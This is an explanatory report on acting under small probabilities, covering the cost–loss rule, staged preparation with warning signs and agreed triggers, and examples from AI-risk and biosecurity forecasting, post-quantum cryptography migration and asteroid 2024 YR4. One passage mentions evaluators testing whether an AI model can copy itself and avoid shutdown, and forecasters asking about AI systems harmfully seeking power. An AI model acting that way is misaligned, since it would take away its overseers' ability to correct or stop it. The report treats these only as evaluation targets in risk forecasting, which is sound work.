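If every risk counted, however improbable, decisions would depend on whoever described the greatest disaster. Suppose someone claims that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing a loss of $10²⁴. The expected loss is $1 trillion, so the cost–loss rule would justify spending almost any available sum to stop the experiment. If a critic argued that the probability was a thousand times lower, the claimant could restore the result by imagining a loss a thousand times larger.

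Forecasters cannot use base rates, tournaments or markets to distinguish a probability of one in a trillion from one in a quadrillion. When probabilities are this small, it may be impossible to tell whether stopping an experiment makes catastrophe less or more likely, since the knowledge gained from it might prevent a different catastrophe. A decision-maker can reasonably refuse to act on such a number until someone supplies evidence for it. This means not applying strict expected-cost reasoning to ungrounded probabilities, and there is no agreed point at which to stop applying it.

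A 1 percent forecast of a technological jump can justify action without the argument from infinite harm. If the jump would cause an avoidable loss of $1 trillion, the cost–loss rule supports a fully effective precaution costing up to $10 billion. The forecast could easily be wrong, since the historical base rates for large jumps ranged from 0.1 to 6.8 percent over five years. But an equally effective precaution costing $500 million would be worth buying at any probability above 0.05 percent, which is below that entire range.

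## Preparing in stages: conditional forecasts, warning signs and agreed triggers

The cost–loss rule compares buying a precaution with doing nothing, but an organisation can often buy part of its protection now and decide on the rest later. It can take cheap steps first, such as listing the systems that a breakthrough would affect, and watch for signs that the breakthrough is getting closer. It can also agree in advance on triggers, the probabilities or measurements that will set off larger steps. Such a plan depends on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else happens first.

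### When waiting beats acting now

Suppose a technological jump has a 2 percent chance of happening within five years and would cost an office $1 billion. Full protection costs $10 million. Doing nothing costs $20 million on average, so buying the protection now is better than never buying it.

The office also has a third option. For $1 million it can make preparations that let it buy the protection later at the same price. It then waits for a warning sign that appears before 90 percent of such jumps, but also appears in 10 percent of cases in which no jump follows. The chance of seeing the sign is

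0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%.

The office therefore expects to spend about $2.2 million on preparation and protection. A 0.2 percent chance of a jump without a warning sign adds an expected loss of $2 million. The total of $4.2 million is $5.8 million less than the cost of acting now, a saving that economists call option value.

The calculation assumes that the office always has time to install the protection. Suppose instead that the time between the sign and the jump is equally likely to be anything from zero to four years. If installation takes one year, a quarter of the jumps that follow a sign come before it is finished, and if it takes two years, half of them do. The table gives average costs in millions of dollars.

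| Plan | Spending | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Buy full protection now | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for the sign, always enough time | 2.2 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Wait for the sign, one-year installation | 2.2 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Wait for the sign, two-year installation | 2.2 | 11 | 13.2 |

Waiting is the better plan only if installation takes less than about 16 months. If it takes two years, the office could spend another $1 million now to cut that to one year. The total would then be $9.7 million, slightly less than the cost of acting immediately. Early steps are especially valuable when they make later ones faster.

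### Judging an indicator

An indicator is useful for a decision if its possible results would lead to different actions. In the example, seeing the sign raises the forecast from 2 to 15.5 percent, and not seeing it lowers the forecast to 0.2 percent. The protection is worth buying if the forecast is above 1 percent, so the office would buy it only if it saw the sign. A sign that could move the forecast only to 3 or 1.8 percent would be useless here, because the office would buy the protection either way.

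The forecasts someone might hold after seeing an indicator, weighted by how likely each one is, must average to their current forecast. If they expect to become more worried whatever the indicator shows, they should raise their forecast now.

The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in a 2023 debate about AI risk among 22 people, split into a concerned group and a sceptical one. It asked participants to find questions, usually resolving by 2030, whose answers would most change their forecasts of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute gives two examples of moderately informative questions, each with a 20 percent chance of resolving Yes.

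| Participant | Forecast now | If Yes | If No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

One way to measure a question's value is to compare it with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. Under the log score, learning the question's answer would give the concerned participant about 5 percent of the improvement the oracle would, and the sceptic about 9 percent. At least half the participants in each group had a question about this informative or better.

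One of the best questions for both groups was whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar organisation would find that an AI model had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration. A No would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

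The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The most informative questions for the concerned participants were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Questions about near-term economic effects, a common subject in public debate, were not very informative for either group.

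Even the best of these questions would barely narrow the gap between the groups, but it can still be a good trigger. The forecast of the sceptic in the table would go from 0.41 to 3.37 percent depending on the answer, which is enough to cross many action thresholds. People with very different forecasts can also agree on a trigger without first agreeing on the risk. One real sceptic wrote that the policy response should be the same for a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as for a 25 percent chance.

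### A condition that had already been met

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then made conditional forecasts of how 13 possible AI capabilities and several safeguards would change that risk.

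| Condition | Median expert's estimate of the annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop people bypassing AI models' restrictions, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. The experts estimated that these would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. Lowering the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 percent would prevent at least 850 deaths a year in expectation. But these figures rest on judgement, and nobody has measured the policies' effects.

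The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025. The survey had asked about the test being passed in early 2026. Anyone who gave both 0.3 and 1.5 percent must have given that outcome at most a 20 percent chance, because a 20 percent chance of a 1.5 percent risk already contributes 0.3 percent.

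The risk is not necessarily 1.5 percent now, because respondents who thought the result was years away may have pictured it arriving along with other advances that had not happened by 2025. The later trial in which AI gave novices no significant help with laboratory work also casts doubt on whether the test measures practical danger. The medians are also slightly odd, since a high test score raised the forecast more than a real ability to help people make a virus did.

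An organisation should ask the same people again now that they know the result, and meanwhile start on any safeguards that will take a long time to introduce. It should also check that a condition has not already been met before adopting it as a trigger.

### Replacing encryption before a quantum computer can break it

The largest current example of staged preparation is the move to post-quantum cryptography. Much of the internet relies on RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, whose security depends on mathematical problems that a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve. Governments and companies are replacing these systems with ones based on problems that such a computer should not be able to solve.

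Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of the security company evolutionQ survey experts every year for the Global Risk Institute on how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key within 24 hours. Experts choose from ranges of probability, so the averages depend on whether the analyst uses the bottom or the top of each range. The middle range, for example, counts as 30 percent if the analyst uses the bottom and 70 percent if the analyst uses the top.

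| Survey | Experts | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 32 | about 14% (top of ranges) | 19–34% | – |
| 2025 | 26 | – | 28–49% | 51–70% |

The first row comes from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) and the second from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (Mosca and Piani, March 2026). If the 2025 experts spread the risk over the decade as the 2024 experts did, their 49 percent would imply about 22 percent within five years.

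Ivezic (2026), in a commentary also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, points out that with so few experts and such wide ranges, it is hard to tell a change of opinion from noise. Half the experts put the ten-year chance at about 50 percent or higher, and seven put it at 5 percent or lower. None of the experts worked in China. The Global Risk Institute's full *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that evolutionQ sells quantum-safe products. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, gives a lower forecast of about one in six by 2035 and 60 percent by 2050.

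To decide when to start replacing encryption, organisations often use a rule that Mosca proposed. Data will be at risk if

secrecy lifetime + migration time > time until the threat arrives.

Suppose an office needs five years to replace its encryption, its messages must stay secret for ten years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 12 years. The office finishes the replacement seven years before the computer arrives, but an adversary can copy messages sent under the old encryption and decrypt them later. Anything the office sends between the end of year two and the end of year five will therefore become readable while it is still sensitive.

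The rule also determines which forecast an office needs. This office needs the chance of a capable machine within 15 years, estimated at 51 to 70 percent in the latest survey. An office with a four-year migration and messages that stay sensitive for one year needs only the five-year figure. A low probability over the next few years can therefore be a poor guide for anyone with long-lived secrets.

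Waiting for a warning sign has the same problem. A sign that comes six years before the machine would leave enough time for a five-year migration, but the migration couldn't protect messages that adversaries had already copied.

### The warnings of late 2026

US officials had set deadlines before the recent cryptographic discoveries became public. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order in June required organisations to use post-quantum methods to protect their most important systems, by 2030 for encryption keys and by 2031 for digital signatures. Federal agencies have until 2035 to finish. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a report on the transition timelines in October.

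On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-discovered attack on lattice problems, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that using the attack against the current standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised continuing the migration, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources.

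The panel also recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. If one method has a 10 percent chance of failing within a decade, the other has a 5 percent chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.5 percent. But AI systems that are good at mathematics could weaken both methods, so the real chance may be higher.

On 2 December, the White House cyber office and two US security agencies issued a separate warning, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*. They announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their migration immediately.

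According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the lattice research. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses were in the "underlying mathematics" of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and the post-quantum standards were unaffected.

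The responses differed in speed. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration deadlines forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. In its statement of 3 December, NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans, and Soghoian reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that the agency will soon publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods. The NCSC also called for urgent action but kept its existing timelines, including the target of 1 January 2031 for the highest-priority work (KBY Technologies, *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*, 2026).

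Moving faster has its own risks. Soghoian warns that a rushed migration costs more than a planned one and can take important systems offline. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because the replacement algorithms are all relatively new. Since officials have not named the affected algorithms, most organisations can't tell which systems to fix first.

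Forecasters had been watching quantum hardware, but this warning came from AI systems doing mathematics. In either case, an organisation can prepare inexpensively by recording where it uses each algorithm, so that it can start replacing weak ones sooner. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends making the ability to change algorithms part of the migration. That would also help if someone later breaks one of the new standards.

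### A 1 percent line for asteroids

Astronomers have a public trigger for responding to small probabilities, and it worked as designed in 2025. According to IFLScience's *Global planetary defense protocols now active following potentially hazardous asteroid discovery*, two international groups respond when an asteroid is probably larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. One group coordinates observations and the other plans possible space missions.

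The estimated probability that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth in December 2032 rose above the 1 percent threshold in late January 2025, a month after the asteroid's discovery. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first impact notification, which WBHM's *Astronomers are tracking an asteroid that could hit Earth in 2032* describes as a call for astronomers to collect more data. IAWN warned that the probability could rise to a few tens of percent by April, when the asteroid would become too faint to observe, but said it would more likely fall back below 1 percent.

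The probability peaked at 3.1 percent. By 23 February new observations had reduced it to 0.004 percent, and IAWN (2025) issued a final notice the next day. Crossing the threshold had led to more observation, an inexpensive step that could settle the question years before the possible impact. Nobody had launched a spacecraft or evacuated a city.

Technology forecasters would find this hard to copy in full. Three centres calculated the asteroid's impact probability from its measured orbit, and a few weeks of observations changed it a thousandfold. No comparable calculation exists for a technological jump. But forecasters can follow IAWN in publishing a threshold in advance, tying it to a modest response and explaining at the start that the alarm will probably end.

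### How triggers fail

A trigger achieves little unless someone is required to act on it, with the authority to do so and money already set aside. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* (2026) reports that Bitcoin has no coordinated plan for replacing its vulnerable cryptography, and cites an estimate that an emergency upgrade would take at least two years and more realistically about seven. *Quantum Horizon* concludes that a timely migration would be finished before a quantum computer arrived, even on an optimistic forecast of 2035, and that the main obstacle is governance.

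Some warning signs appear only when the event happens. If the sign in the two-stage example always came too late, waiting for it would cost $22.2 million on average, more than doing nothing. A sign can come too late when the trigger is based on an old estimate. In 2019 researchers thought breaking RSA would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. An office might have set its trigger at half that number to leave a safety margin. By May 2025 a better method had reduced the requirement to less than one million, so a machine could break RSA long before it reached the office's trigger. The office should set the trigger at a fraction of the latest estimate and update it whenever the estimate changes.

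Secret research can also remove the warning time. In the 2025 quantum survey, most of the 22 experts who answered a question about such research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. An organisation that needs three years to respond should therefore not rely on a public sign that normally comes four years ahead.

People may also change a trigger after it has been met. After AI matched the virologists, someone who wanted to avoid acting could say that the test had never measured practical danger. The laboratory trial gives that argument some support, so it could be either a fair correction or an excuse. People should write down beforehand what they will forecast after each possible result and what evidence would justify changing the trigger, so that the difference is easier to see. A sceptic who promised to raise their forecast from 1 to 3.37 percent after the event, but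 left it at 1 percent, would have to explain what else had changed.
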